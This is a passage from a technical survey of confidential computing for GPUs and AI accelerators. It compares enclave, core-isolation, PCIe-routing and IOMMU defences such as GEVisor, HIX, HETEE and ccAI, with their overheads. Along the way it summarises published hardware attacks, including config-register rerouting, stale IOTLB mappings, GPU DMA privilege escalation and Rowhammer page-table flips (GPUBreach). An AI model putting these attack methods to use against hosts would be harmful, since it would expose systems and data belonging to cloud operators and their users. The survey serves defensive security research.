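GEVisor's reported overhead averages 13.1% for nine image-recognition models and 18% for Rodinia, a collection of general GPU benchmarks. These figures are relative to a system that already ran the GPU's runtime library inside an SGX enclave, although the abstract describes them as overheads over native GPU computation. Moving the library into the enclave adds overhead too. AlexNet, an early image classifier, took 16 seconds with the unmodified library, 22 seconds with the library in an enclave, and 25 seconds with both the enclave and GEVisor. Across all nine models, the total time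 with both was about 54% higher than with the unmodified library.

GEVisor adds its overhead when data moves. In a matrix multiplication test, the GPU's computing time stayed at 301 milliseconds, while the time to copy a 4 MB result back to the CPU doubled from 30 to 60 milliseconds. Two enclaves sharing the GPU in parallel ran about 52% slower than two unprotected programs.

### What a shared core gives away

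Under GEVisor, the enclave and the hostile operating system take turns on a core. Revoking page permissions stops the operating system from accessing the GPU, but traces of the enclave's work remain in the core's caches, small buffers and branch predictors. An attacker whose code runs on the core next can time that code to infer what the enclave did.

Transient-execution attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown can reveal data directly. A modern CPU runs some instructions before determining whether they are needed and discards the results if they are not. The discarded work still changes the caches, and an attacker can sometimes read a secret from that change.

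Confidential virtual machines have the same weakness. Asad and colleagues note that on SEV-SNP, the guest and hypervisor share caches, branch predictors, prefetchers and execution ports. A hostile hypervisor is unusually well placed to exploit them because it controls when the guest runs. *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) describes tools that interrupt an enclave after every instruction, or make it repeat the same instructions as often as the attacker likes.

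An attacker can use leaked secrets to defeat accelerator isolation without changing the page tables. The Foreshadow attack on SGX exposed an enclave's entire memory and the processor's attestation key. With that key, an attacker could present a fake enclave as genuine and request the key that decrypts a model's weights.

Hyperthreads let an attacker run at the same time as the enclave. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) attack an SEV-SNP guest from the other thread of its core. The hypervisor flips an undocumented control bit, which shifts the guest's stack pointer, the register that tracks where a program keeps its temporary data. The attack recovered an RSA private key and bypassed a password check. The flaw affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, according to *StackWarp* (2026), a press release from the researchers' centre, CISPA. AMD reports in its bulletin *SEV-SNP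 Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* that it has released mitigations.

Flushing a core's state at each switch helps against some of these attacks, but it takes time and works only for state that software can clear. A more thorough solution is to let the enclave keep the core.

### Cores carved out of a parent machine

AWS sells a version of this as Nitro Enclaves. A customer gives up some of the CPU cores and memory of an ordinary virtual machine, called the parent instance. The parent's kernel releases them as if someone had unplugged the hardware. AWS's Nitro hypervisor then uses them to create a separate virtual machine for the enclave.

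The enclave gets at least one full core, including both hyperthreads, and keeps its cores until it ends. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves*, CPU 0 and its sibling threads must stay with the parent, and the enclave's cores and memory must come from the same NUMA node, a group of cores with nearby memory. Even the parent's administrators can't access the enclave's cores or memory, according to AWS's user guide, *What is Nitro Enclaves?*.

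This protects the CPU side of a job but does not give the enclave an accelerator. The enclave has no external network or persistent storage and can communicate only with its parent, through a local socket. The customer also has to trust the Nitro hypervisor, which assigns the cores and enforces the separation.

AWS already treats cores this way for most of its ordinary virtual machines. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that fixed-performance instances keep their cores for as long as they run. Cheaper "burstable" instances may use the same core one after another, and the hypervisor clears the core's state between them. Two customers never run on the two hyperthreads of one core at the same time.

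### Removing the hypervisor from the enclave's cores

Zhou and colleagues observed that large clouds give most virtual machines a fixed set of cores and amount of memory, so the hypervisor does little besides isolate them. Their design, core slicing, uses simple hardware for that isolation instead. It divides a server into slices, each with its own cores, memory and I/O devices. Each slice's guest runs at the highest privilege level on its cores, with no hypervisor beneath it.

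Each core has registers that list the address ranges it may use, including those of device registers. Trusted code fills in these lists and locks them before the guest starts, and even the guest's kernel can't change them until the core resets. To reserve an accelerator for an enclave, the trusted code would list the accelerator's MMIO range only on the enclave's cores. Another locked register limits which cores the guest can interrupt. The IOMMU still has to check DMA.

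1. A small trusted program on a separate management core checks that no two slices share a core, a memory range or a device.
2. It resets the cores chosen for the new slice, and each one starts in a trusted loader.
3. The loader sets and locks the registers, wipes the slice's memory and starts the guest.
4. When the slice ends, the management core resets its cores before another guest can use them.

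GEVisor must revoke access whenever an enclave pauses, while core slicing revokes it only once, at the end. The trusted code totals 4,826 lines and does not intervene while the guest runs.

The design's main drawback is that it needs new hardware. Zhou and colleagues built one prototype on a RISC-V board whose existing memory-protection registers could provide most of the isolation. The board couldn't reset one core at a time, so slices with locked registers had to stay fixed from boot. It also had no IOMMU. They used a second prototype, on Intel CPUs, to measure speed, but it provided no isolation, and its devices were a network card and an SSD. The case for protecting an accelerator this way therefore rests on the design rather than on either prototype.

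Slices ran as fast as an unvirtualised machine, while ordinary virtual machines were 10% slower on a graph analysis program and 12% slower on a database. On a small test processor, doubling the number of protection registers used 3% more chip resources, and adding resets for individual cores used another 1.7%.

Each slice needs contiguous memory, so a server could have enough free memory in total but no single block large enough for a new slice. Zhou and colleagues checked two months of records from a Microsoft Azure cluster and found that this would have blocked fewer than 0.3% of the virtual machines. Cloud companies would also lose live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server.

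### Keeping the hypervisor at a distance

*Sharing is leaking* (Castes and Baumann, 2024) describes how to get much of the same protection as core slicing by changing only software and firmware. In its "core-gapped" confidential virtual machines, the hypervisor still manages the guest but never runs on the guest's cores.

A modified version of the RMM, the trusted manager in Arm CCA, binds each virtual CPU to the first core it runs on until the host destroys that virtual CPU. The RMM does not run the virtual CPU on another core or let another guest use the bound core. If the guest needs the hypervisor, the RMM writes the request to shared memory and the hypervisor handles it from a different core.

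Interrupts made this slow at first because each tick of the guest's timer required two exchanges with the hypervisor. Castes and Baumann let the RMM handle timers and interrupts between the guest's own cores, which cut the exchanges in a CPU benchmark from 37,712 to 1,324. This also gave the guest a trusted source of time. The whole modification added 860 lines to the RMM.

With 16 cores for each system, the core-gapped guest used 15, left one for the hypervisor, and performed about as well as an ordinary virtual machine that used all 16. However, a network card emulated in software lost 30–70% of its throughput because every operation involved the hypervisor. With a card assigned directly to the guest, throughput was up to 5% higher than normal for large messages, and latency rose by 10–20 microseconds. The results for direct assignment are encouraging for accelerators, which guests usually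 also control directly, although device interrupts still went through the host.

These tests compared core-gapped guests with non-confidential ones on an Arm server that lacked CCA, so they measured speed without its hardware isolation. Moving the design to other CPUs could be difficult. Intel TDX has a similar trusted module, but the processor loads only versions that Intel has signed. On AMD SEV-SNP, no trusted software sits between the guest and the hypervisor, so there is no obvious place to put the binding.

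Core gapping doesn't control access to devices. The RMM would also have to map the accelerator for one guest only, as it does in ACAI. Together, core gapping and this mapping would enforce the whitepaper's rule without relying on the ordinary hypervisor: only one guest could reach the accelerator, and no other guest or host software could run on that guest's cores.

*HyperTEE* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead moves enclave management, such as handling page tables and attestation keys, to dedicated cores and leaves the enclaves on ordinary ones. The management cores also set which memory each device may reach by DMA. This design protects the management code and slows enclaves by about 2%, but an enclave can still leak secrets through the core it shares with other software.

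### Which side channels remain

Castes and Baumann reviewed the transient-execution flaws and CPU bugs disclosed since 2018. More than 30 broke isolation within a core. Only one, CrossTalk, leaked enough between cores to need a security advisory and a response from cloud companies. It used a buffer that several cores shared. NetSpectre leaked data over a network, but at fewer than 10 bits per hour in a cloud. This is strong evidence for dedicated cores, though it covers only flaws researchers have found.

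| Source of the leak | Enclave and attacker take turns on a core | Enclave keeps the whole core |
|---|---|---|
| First-level cache, branch predictors, internal buffers | Open | Closed |
| The core's other hyperthread | Open | Closed |
| Page faults that the hypervisor handles | Open | Closed in core slicing, probably open in core-gapped machines |
| Last-level cache | Open | Open unless the hardware partitions it |
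| Power use and memory traffic | Open | Open |

Page faults reveal which parts of memory a program uses. Core slicing removes this leak because the guest manages a fixed block of memory itself. A core-gapped guest still depends on the hypervisor for memory, so the hypervisor can presumably observe some of its faults.

The last-level cache often serves many cores. In core slicing's RISC-V tests, a neighbouring slice that kept filling the shared cache slowed one program by almost 50%. The same contention lets an attacker learn about a neighbour's memory use. When Zhou and colleagues gave each slice its own part of the cache, the slowdown fell below 5%. The remaining slowdown came from the memory controller, which the slices still shared.

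Accelerators also add traffic to that shared path. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns a timing channel between GPUs that use the same host memory. Core allocation can't close such a channel, because GPUs read and write host memory without going through a CPU core. For the same reason, core allocation can't stop another PCIe device from sending requests directly to the accelerator.

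## How is the PCIe path to the accelerator closed to other software and devices?

Page tables and core permissions determine which software can use the accelerator's addresses, but they have no effect once an access leaves the CPU. The access then travels over PCIe as a packet, and privileged software can change the settings that determine which device receives it. Other devices can also send packets to the accelerator.

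### How a packet reaches its device

Every PCIe device has base address registers (BARs), which hold the starting addresses of the ranges it responds to. The BIOS fills them at boot, after determining how much address space each device needs. Each branch of the PCIe tree begins at a bridge, such as a port of a PCIe switch. The bridge has a lower and an upper address limit, and the range between them includes the addresses of all the devices below the bridge.

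In their conference slides, Jang and colleagues give the example of a GPU with the address range 0x1000 to 0x1fff. When a program writes the value 1 to address 0x1042, the root complex puts the address and the value into a packet and sends it down the branch whose range includes 0x1042. Any bridge on the way routes the packet by the same rule. Because the address is in the GPU's range, the GPU treats the packet as a write to offset 0x42 in that range.

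Software changes BARs and bridge limits by sending configuration requests, a different kind of packet. Each request identifies its target by bus, device and function number and gives the offset of the register to change. Operating systems need these requests to add devices and rearrange address ranges, so privileged software can normally change the routing at any time.

An attacker can use this to redirect the enclave's traffic. In a second example from the slides, the attacker swaps the address ranges of the GPU and an untrusted device. The enclave's page tables still lead to the same physical address, so checking them reveals nothing wrong, but the packets now go to the untrusted device. If the enclave then tries to agree on an encryption key with the GPU, it may agree on one with the untrusted device instead. Checking the route beforehand doesn't help much because the attacker can change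 it right after the check, so the route has to stay fixed for as long as the enclave uses the accelerator.

### One owner for the GPU

HIX, Jang and colleagues' modified version of SGX, secures both the page mapping and the route. Only the GPU enclave, which holds most of the driver, can access the GPU's registers and memory over MMIO. Users' programs run in other enclaves and send requests to the GPU enclave. A small part of the driver stays in the operating system for harmless tasks such as assigning virtual addresses.

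Two new CPU instructions register the GPU to its owner.

1. The GPU enclave calls EGCREATE with the GPU's bus, device and function number. The CPU confirms through the root complex that this is a physical GPU, which rules out an emulated one, and that no other enclave owns it. It then records the GPU's number next to the enclave's ID.
2. The enclave calls EGADD to register the GPU's MMIO regions. For each one, the CPU checks that the virtual address belongs to the enclave and the physical address to the GPU, and stores the pair in a second table.
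3. The enclave reads the GPU's BIOS and verifies that it is genuine. It then resets the GPU to remove any program an attacker may have left there.

The CPU keeps both tables in encrypted memory that software can't access. It consults them whenever its cache of recent address translations lacks the one it needs and it has to turn to the operating system's page tables. Before adding a translation for a GPU address to the cache, HIX makes four comparisons:

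- The running process must be the enclave that owns the GPU.
- The virtual address in the new entry must be the one that the enclave requested.
- The virtual address must match the one in the table of registered regions.
- The physical address must match the one in the same table.

If any comparison fails, the CPU denies the access. The check on the running process keeps all other software, including the kernel, away from the GPU. The address checks prevent the operating system from redirecting the enclave's accesses. SGX already makes similar comparisons for enclave memory, so HIX can reuse part of that circuitry.

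### Freezing the route

EGCREATE also turns on what Jang and colleagues call MMIO lockdown. From then on, the root complex inspects configuration writes and discards any that would change the address ranges or routing of the GPU or the bridges above it. It can identify these writes from the target's number and the register's offset in each packet.

An attacker could still change the route before the lockdown. HIX therefore includes the values of the frozen registers in the GPU enclave's measurement, and the enclave validates the route when it starts.

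The lockdown also blocks one legitimate operation, in which software writes all ones to a BAR and reads back the result to find out how much address space the device needs. Jang and colleagues suggest allowing writes of all ones. The root complex would then have to restore the old value itself, because the lockdown would block software from doing so.

A hypervisor can provide similar protection against its guests without new hardware. PCIe gives each device function a 4 KB page of configuration registers in the memory map, so the hypervisor can use the second-stage table to hide these pages in the same way as the accelerator's other registers. On Intel and AMD machines, it must also intercept configuration accesses made through I/O ports, an older method. If the hypervisor may be hostile, a small trusted monitor like the one in ASGARD would have to take over the configuration pages of the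 accelerator and of every bridge above it.

HIX also protects the data on the GPU when the operating system kills the GPU enclave. The dead enclave remains the registered owner, so no other software can use the GPU, not even a new GPU enclave. The GPU becomes usable again only after a cold boot, which clears its memory and registers as well as the ownership tables. If the operating system instead requests that the enclave stop, the enclave aborts the GPU's work, clears the data and returns the GPU to the operating system.

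This keeps the data safe, but killing a single process makes the GPU unusable until someone restarts the whole machine. Although HIX doesn't guarantee availability, this would still be awkward in a cloud, where restarting a server could interrupt its other customers.

### Why HIX still encrypts DMA

The lockdown protects packets from the CPU to the GPU, but the operating system can still choose which pages a DMA transfer uses or tamper with the IOMMU's tables. SGX also blocks devices from accessing enclave memory, so the data must pass through a bounce buffer.

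HIX encrypts the data that the user's enclave and the GPU exchange through the buffer. The user's enclave, the GPU enclave and the GPU first agree on a shared key. The user's enclave then puts encrypted data in the buffer, the GPU copies it, and a program on the GPU decrypts it, so the GPU needs no encryption hardware. Results return the same way. An attacker can't get the key from the GPU's memory because HIX controls MMIO access to it. Commands go over the protected MMIO path without encryption.

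To test the design, Jang and colleagues connected a real NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 to a virtual machine on an Intel Core i7-6700. The hypervisor emulated the new instructions and the address checks, and an emulated root port enforced the lockdown. They used the GTX 580, which had 1.5 GB of memory and was already old in 2019, because their open-source driver did not support newer cards.

On nine programs from the Rodinia benchmarks, HIX was 26.8% slower on average than the same driver without protection. Pathfinder, which copies 256 MB to the GPU and does little computation on the data, slowed the most, taking 154% longer. Gaussian elimination, which spends 88% of its time computing, ran about as fast as it did without protection.

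Three short programs lower the average slowdown somewhat. They ran faster under HIX, two of them in about half the time, because HIX takes less time to initialise a task. The other six programs had a mean slowdown of about 59%.

The matrix tests show most clearly that the overhead comes from transfers. Jang and colleagues added and multiplied 11,264 by 11,264 matrices, and each operation moved 1,452 MB.

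| Operation | Without HIX | With HIX | Extra time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2.08 s | 4.88 s | 2.80 s | 135% |
| Multiplication | 44.92 s | 47.77 s | 2.85 s | 6.34% |

The extra time is almost the same, though multiplication takes far longer. It is roughly two seconds per gigabyte. At that rate, loading a language model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each would take almost half a minute longer. That would hardly matter for a server that loads the model once and keeps it on the GPU. Newer processors should also encrypt faster.

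Sharing the GPU adds further overhead, because each user has a separate GPU context and the GPU must switch between contexts to encrypt and decrypt their data. Compared with the unprotected driver serving the same number of simultaneous users, HIX was 45.2% slower with two users and 39.7% slower with four.

### Requests from other devices

HIX makes its four comparisons in the CPU, so they don't apply to a packet that another device sends. Suppose a network card and a GPU are below the same PCIe switch. If the card sends a request for an address in the GPU's range, the switch can pass it to the GPU without involving the CPU or the root complex. This peer-to-peer traffic lets a network card place incoming data directly in GPU memory, and lets GPUs exchange data without going through the host. It could also let an attacker who controls the card read a model's weights from the GPU.

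Jang and colleagues exclude peer-to-peer transfers from HIX and leave them for future work. But an attacker's device can still send peer-to-peer requests even if the enclave does not use them, so the switch has to block or divert those requests.

PCIe has an optional feature for this called Access Control Services (ACS). It adds settings to switch ports and some other components, of which three matter most here:

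- **Request redirection** sends a peer-to-peer request up to the root complex instead of directly to the other device. There the IOMMU can check whether the sender may use the address.
- **Source validation** blocks a request if the sender's ID doesn't belong to the branch it came from. A device therefore can't pose as one on another branch.
- **Translation blocking** rejects requests marked as already translated by the IOMMU. Without it, a hostile device could add the mark itself and avoid the check.

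Redirection makes the path longer and uses capacity at the root complex, so operators who give a whole server to one customer often turn it off for speed. Its settings are in configuration registers, so a hostile hypervisor could also turn it off. A lockdown like HIX's would need to freeze these settings along with the address registers.

ACS can't separate all devices. Some switches don't support it. The functions of a single card, such as the graphics and audio controllers on many graphics cards, may exchange data internally, where no switch can block the transfer. Some older bridges also replace the IDs of the devices below them with their own, so the IOMMU can't tell those devices apart.

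Linux puts devices that it can't isolate from each other into one IOMMU group. Before it gives a virtual machine direct control of one device in a group, it requires that no host driver is actively using the others and that none of them belongs to another virtual machine. Without this rule, a host that gave an enclave a GPU but kept a network card from the same group could instruct the card to read the GPU's memory, and no IOMMU setting would stop it.

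Giving both devices to the enclave takes control of the card away from the host but doesn't block traffic between the devices. The enclave must then either trust the card's firmware or keep the card inactive. A cloud company that wants to rent out accelerators separately therefore needs servers with each accelerator behind a port that supports ACS. None of these controls apply to NVLink, because its traffic between GPUs doesn't go over PCIe.

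### A switch under separate control

Another approach is to take control of the switch away from the host entirely. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes HETEE, which does this with Broadcom's ExpressFabric switch chips and a separate computer called the security controller. The security controller is connected to the switch's management port, so it writes the routing tables and determines which devices each host can see. A hostile hypervisor can change the address registers on its own side, but it can't create a route to an accelerator that the controller has removed.

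This makes it possible to move accelerators between ordinary and confidential work:

1. A user checks the controller through attestation, agrees on a key with it, and requests accelerators.
2. The controller takes them from the host by changing the switch's routing tables. It can force the host to stop a job that is still running.
3. It clears the accelerators, since ordinary programs may have left code or data there.
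4. The user sends encrypted programs and data through a task queue, which is the only interface between the host and the controller.
5. When the task ends, the controller clears the accelerators again and may return them to the host.

Clearing data from an accelerator is harder than moving the accelerator. On an NVIDIA TITAN X, a software reset took 975 milliseconds and cleared the main types of GPU memory, but Zhu and colleagues could not tell whether it cleared everything else. Turning off the power cleared everything, but it took minutes. They suggest combining the GPU's own reset functions with programs that overwrite its memory, which removes most known leftover data in an acceptable time.

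The 2019 design runs the GPU driver on the controller and separates users' tasks with containers, so the trusted code includes Linux, the driver and the AI software. *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) moves the driver and AI software to small servers inside the device, each running an enclave. The controller checks each enclave when it starts and, when it ends, restores its server and accelerators to a secure state. One device manages all the accelerators in a server rack.

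This version reduced throughput by at most 2.17% for inference and 0.95% for training with ResNet152, an image classifier. In the 2019 prototype, overheads averaged 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training across six image classifiers on NVIDIA Tesla M40 GPUs, and the time for a single inference more than doubled. That prototype is weak evidence for the design because it ran the GPU driver on the untrusted host and used a simple PCIe bridge instead of the ExpressFabric switch. Zhu and colleagues ran the driver on the host because they could find no suitable one for the controller's Arm processor.

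Zhu and colleagues estimated that the extra hardware for eight GPUs (the controller, two switch chips and their circuit boards) would cost $2,779, about 4% of the price of eight Tesla V100s at the time. This estimate doesn't include the small servers that the 2020 design added.

The 2019 design leaves data between the controller and the accelerators unencrypted, so someone who opened the device could read it with a probe. Zhu and colleagues propose a tamper-resistant case, possibly with self-destructing circuits and a wire mesh that detects intrusion.

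HETEE doesn't need a TEE on the host's CPU, because the host handles only encrypted tasks. But users have to package their programs for its task queue, and the data centre needs the special switch.

### A filter in front of the accelerator

ccAI leaves the server's PCIe tree alone and puts a security controller directly in front of the accelerator. Its designers, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ccAI*, wanted to protect older accelerators without changing their drivers or the programs that use them. (Chenxu Wang is the first author of both this paper and the survey of 51 designs.)

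Every packet to or from the accelerator passes through the controller. A packet's header gives its type, the sender and receiver, and often a memory address. The controller uses a first table of rules to block packets from unauthorised senders. It then uses a second table to decide how to handle the rest, based on their type, sender, receiver and any memory address.

| Packet | Examples | Action |
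|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | Requests from another virtual machine or device | Block |
| Sensitive | Prompts, model weights, results | Encrypt or decrypt, and check integrity |
| Not secret, but open to misuse | Commands, register values, generic model code | Check integrity and verify values, such as the page-table address |
| General | Interrupts, status reads | Pass unchanged |

The enclave is a confidential virtual machine with a small kernel module, the Adaptor, that works with the controller. When the unmodified driver sends data to the accelerator, the Adaptor encrypts it and puts it in a bounce buffer. The accelerator reads the buffer by DMA, and the controller decrypts the data on its way in, so the accelerator receives plaintext and needs no security features of its own for this step. Authorised users can add rules through the Adaptor, which sends them encrypted to the controller.

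The header can't prove who sent a packet, because a malicious device could forge the sender's ID. Requests from the CPU also normally carry an ID belonging to the root complex, whichever virtual machine issued them, so the ID alone wouldn't distinguish the enclave from the hypervisor. ccAI needs the integrity check to verify the sender, because only the enclave and the controller have the key.

Encryption also protects ccAI against the redirection attack. HIX prevents the attacker from changing the route. Under ccAI, a hostile hypervisor can still send the enclave's data to the wrong device, but that device can't decrypt it. A bridged accelerator that relies on access control alone, with plaintext on the bus, has no protection against redirection unless its route is fixed.

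The link between the controller and the accelerator carries plaintext, so Wang and colleagues propose sealing both in a chassis with pressure and temperature sensors, whose readings become part of the attestation. The controller also resets the accelerator after each task.

The controller was built on an FPGA and tested with five devices, which were NVIDIA's A100 and T4, a consumer card from NVIDIA's RTX 4090 series, Tenstorrent's N150d NPU and Enflame's S60. This range tests compatibility much better than a single old GPU would. For a single 512-token request, latency rose by at most 2.40% on every device.

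Most of the detailed results come from Llama-2-7B on the A100. ccAI increased total response time by between 0.05% and 5.67%, with increases of at most 1.53% for batches of up to 12 requests and just over 5% for batches of 24 or more. The time to the first token increased by as much as 6.13% in one test, slightly above the paper's stated maximum overhead of 5.67%. When GPU memory was scarce and the system had to move intermediate data to host memory and back, ccAI added less than 2%.

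These low figures depend on improvements to an earlier version, in which the Adaptor requested details of each DMA transfer from the controller and notified it separately about every small piece of data. Wang and colleagues grouped these messages, used the CPU's encryption instructions and spread the encryption over more cores. Without those changes, responses took roughly eight to ten times as long.

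ccAI adds about 3,100 lines of code to the virtual machine. On the FPGA, the filter uses only 5% of the controller's logic, measured in lookup tables, while the parts that encrypt data and check integrity use 80%. Deciding which packets may pass is therefore cheap in hardware compared with protecting their contents.

Only six of the 34 designs for separate accelerators in Wang and colleagues' survey control access on the PCIe path itself. *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) combines a controller with a TEE on the CPU, as ccAI does.

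ccAI's main limitation for large AI models is scale. Each controller serves one accelerator and one virtual machine. Wang and colleagues tested models with up to 83 billion parameters, but fitted the largest onto a single GPU by reducing its weights to two bits each. They think a later version could give each of several accelerators its own rules and secure channel. It would also have to work with GPUs on NVIDIA's SXM modules, which don't plug into a standard PCIe slot. That would require a connection whose packet format is public, with headers that the controller can read.

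## How is the accelerator confined to its own enclave's memory?

An accelerator that only one enclave can use may still be able to read and write memory that belongs to others. It fetches commands and data by DMA, which bypasses the CPU's page tables. The IOMMU therefore has to limit which parts of host memory the accelerator can reach.

### How the IOMMU checks a request

A GPU has its own page tables, which translate the addresses that GPU programs use. In NVIDIA's tables, each entry includes a two-bit field that shows whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. If the page is in the host's memory, the GPU sends a read or write request over PCIe. Without an IOMMU, the address in this request is a physical address and no hardware checks it. Only the GPU driver verifies access rights, and it does so when it creates the mapping.

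With an IOMMU, the request contains a device address, which has no meaning until the IOMMU translates it.

1. The IOMMU reads the sender's bus, device and function number from the request and uses it to select the I/O page table for that device.
2. It looks up the device address in this table. The entry gives a physical page and the device's permission to read it, write it or both.
3. If the table has no entry for the address, or the entry doesn't allow the access, the IOMMU refuses the request and reports a fault. Otherwise it inserts the physical address and forwards the request to memory.
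4. It stores the translation in a cache, the IOTLB, so that later requests to the same page don't need another lookup.

To give a GPU a 2 MB buffer, for example, the software that manages the table could add 512 entries for 4 KB pages. Any request outside those pages would fail. Another device could reach different memory with the same device addresses, because it has a different table.

### Who controls the table

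Suppose a hypervisor reserves a GPU's registers for one enclave and removes its own CPU access to the enclave's DMA buffer, but can still write the I/O page tables. If an attacker controls the hypervisor, they can map the buffer for a network card and have the card copy out the model's weights. They can also change the GPU's table so that the GPU reads its input from pages they have filled, or writes its results to pages they can read. The enclave would not detect any of this, because it would still give the GPU the same device addresses.

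The enclave, or something it trusts, has to control the I/O page tables of the accelerator and of every other device that could reach the buffer. ASGARD's monitor therefore takes over the IOMMU's registers at boot, before the host can use them.

Memory encryption alone is not enough. *sIOPMP* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a device without the key can't read encrypted memory but may be able to put an old encrypted copy back at the same address. AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA therefore also check which owner or world a physical page belongs to. Even if a hostile hypervisor adds a private page to a device's table, this check blocks the device from accessing it.

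The second check doesn't protect the shared bounce buffer that a bridged accelerator normally has to use. If the data there is unencrypted, only the I/O page tables prevent other devices from accessing it.

### What an unconfined GPU can do

Zhiting Zhu (not the Zhu who designed HETEE), Kim and colleagues wrote an early study of GPU-based DMA attacks, *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, a preprint dated November 2016 on the website of Mark Silberstein's group at the Technion. They assumed an attacker who can load code into the operating system's kernel for a short time and then wants to keep secret access with ordinary privileges.

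One attack altered NVIDIA's driver in memory so that it would map any page of host memory for an ordinary GPU program. The other replaced the code on a small management processor inside the GPU so that the processor could read and write host memory without help from any CPU program. Both attacks gave an ordinary process root privileges by changing its record in the kernel.

Both attacks worked if the IOMMU was off or in pass-through mode, where device addresses are physical addresses. With the IOMMU on, the attacker also had to get around the I/O page table. Zhu, Kim and colleagues concluded that the IOMMU hardware could have stopped all their attacks, and that the weak point was how Linux 3.16 managed it.

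| Linux setting | When Linux removes a mapping | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Off or pass-through | No effect on the device | The device can reach host memory without a permission check |
| Deferred | Linux clears the entire IOTLB within 10 milliseconds, or sooner if many removals are waiting | The device can briefly use the old mapping |
| Strict | Linux immediately clears the cached copy of that mapping | Other outdated copies can remain |

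### Closing the gaps

The IOTLB can hold stale translations because it doesn't update itself when the page table changes. With the IOMMU in strict mode, Zhu, Kim and colleagues added a malicious entry to the table, had the GPU use it, and then erased it without invalidating the cached copy. The GPU could still use the cached translation after the entry was gone from the table.

On a nearly idle machine, the cached copy of the translation lasted more than 24 hours, when the test was stopped. Network traffic shortened its life by filling the cache with other translations, but the copy was still usable after an hour of web radio or a minute of 480p video. Deferred mode defeated the attack because it regularly cleared the whole cache, but the attacker could switch Linux to strict mode by changing one kernel variable.

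They left a mode with the strengths of both for future work. A reserved accelerator may not need such a mode. A trusted monitor could map its buffers once, keep the mappings for as long as the enclave uses the accelerator, and clear the whole translation cache at the end. The host couldn't add a malicious entry, because only the monitor could write to the table. This is harder for a network card whose buffers change all the time. Feng and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which clearing cached translations reduced I/O throughput by 20–30%.

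An IOMMU controls access by whole pages, so a device that can access a 200-byte message on a 4 KB page can also reach the other 3,896 bytes, which may hold unrelated secrets. Software can avoid this by giving each buffer its own pages or by copying small messages to a separate area that stays mapped for the device. Separate pages waste almost no memory for model weights, which fill many whole pages. The driver's command and status structures need more care because they are small and could share pages with other data.

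PCIe's optional Address Translation Services (ATS) feature lets a device request an address translation from the IOMMU and cache it. The device then marks later requests as already translated, and the IOMMU normally accepts them. A compromised device could forge this mark, or keep using an old translation after confirming that it has deleted it.

The simplest defence is to turn ATS off for any device that the enclave doesn't trust, though this may slow the device's access to host memory. Translation blocking in PCIe switches also rejects requests marked as already translated. The host must not be able to reverse either setting. Another option is to check the physical address again after translation, which makes the mark irrelevant.

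At start-up, an IOMMU gives no protection until software has filled in its tables and turned it on. Before then, a device with hostile firmware could alter the monitor as it loads into memory. Schneider and colleagues describe two ways to start a TEE's trusted code safely. Most TEEs in their survey use one of these, a chain of trust that begins with the first code to run after a reset, so the trusted code can be ready before any untrusted component is active.

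Some Intel and AMD designs instead use a late launch, which doesn't rely on the code that ran earlier. Special CPU instructions suspend all other software and disable I/O devices and interrupts. The hardware then loads, measures and verifies a signed module. To close the gap, this module would have to set up the I/O page tables before it lets the devices resume. GEVisor starts through Intel's version of late launch.

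### Memory faults that turn the GPU against its host

The oldest of these problems, an IOMMU that is turned off, is still common. In 2016, Ubuntu, CentOS, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and openSUSE all shipped with Intel's IOMMU off, partly for speed and partly because NVIDIA's peer-to-peer transfers required it to be off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) still describes this default as common on Ubuntu, and *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that BIOS settings also leave the IOMMU off by default.

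By 2016, NVIDIA had begun to require signed code for some of the GPU's management processors, which should make that attack harder on newer cards. But attackers no longer need even brief access to the kernel. An ordinary GPU program can be enough if it exploits Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips. When a program accesses some rows of memory cells very rapidly, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and bits there can flip.

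*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate this on a separate GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000, and used the flipped bits to make AI models less accurate. In 2026, researchers targeted the GPU's page tables, which are in the same memory. Two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gained access to all of the CPU's memory this way, but only when the IOMMU was off.

The attack in *GPUBreach* works even with the IOMMU enabled. A flipped bit makes one of the attacker's page table entries point to another page table, which lets the attacker edit their own mappings, including the field that directs an access to host memory. The attacker then writes false messages to the driver's shared buffers, which the IOMMU allows the GPU to access.

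The researchers found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver used values from these buffers without checking them. The attack on the driver worked across versions 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It also worked with simulated bit flips on two other GPUs, where the researchers hadn't observed real ones. Stricter I/O page tables wouldn't help, because the GPU needs to write to these buffers. The driver has to copy each message to memory that the GPU can't reach, then check the copied values before using them.

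NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer was to turn on error correction (ECC). On these cards, ECC can correct one flipped bit in 16 bytes of data and detect two, but three flips can look like a single error, causing ECC to change the wrong bit. Lin and colleagues produced far more flips than earlier attacks by accessing the rows next to their target more often than the decoy rows used to get past the memory's built-in defences. In four memory banks of an A6000 with ECC on, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it missed.

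Of the detected errors, 26 were suitable for an attack. The GPU stops after such an error, but its programs can keep running for about 10 milliseconds and use the corrupted data. With the IOMMU off, an attacker can gain root privileges on the host in less than one millisecond. With the IOMMU on, Lin and colleagues gained root only by combining the single undetected error with the driver bugs from GPUBreach. The IOMMU therefore cut the number of errors that led to a demonstrated takeover of the host from 27 to one.

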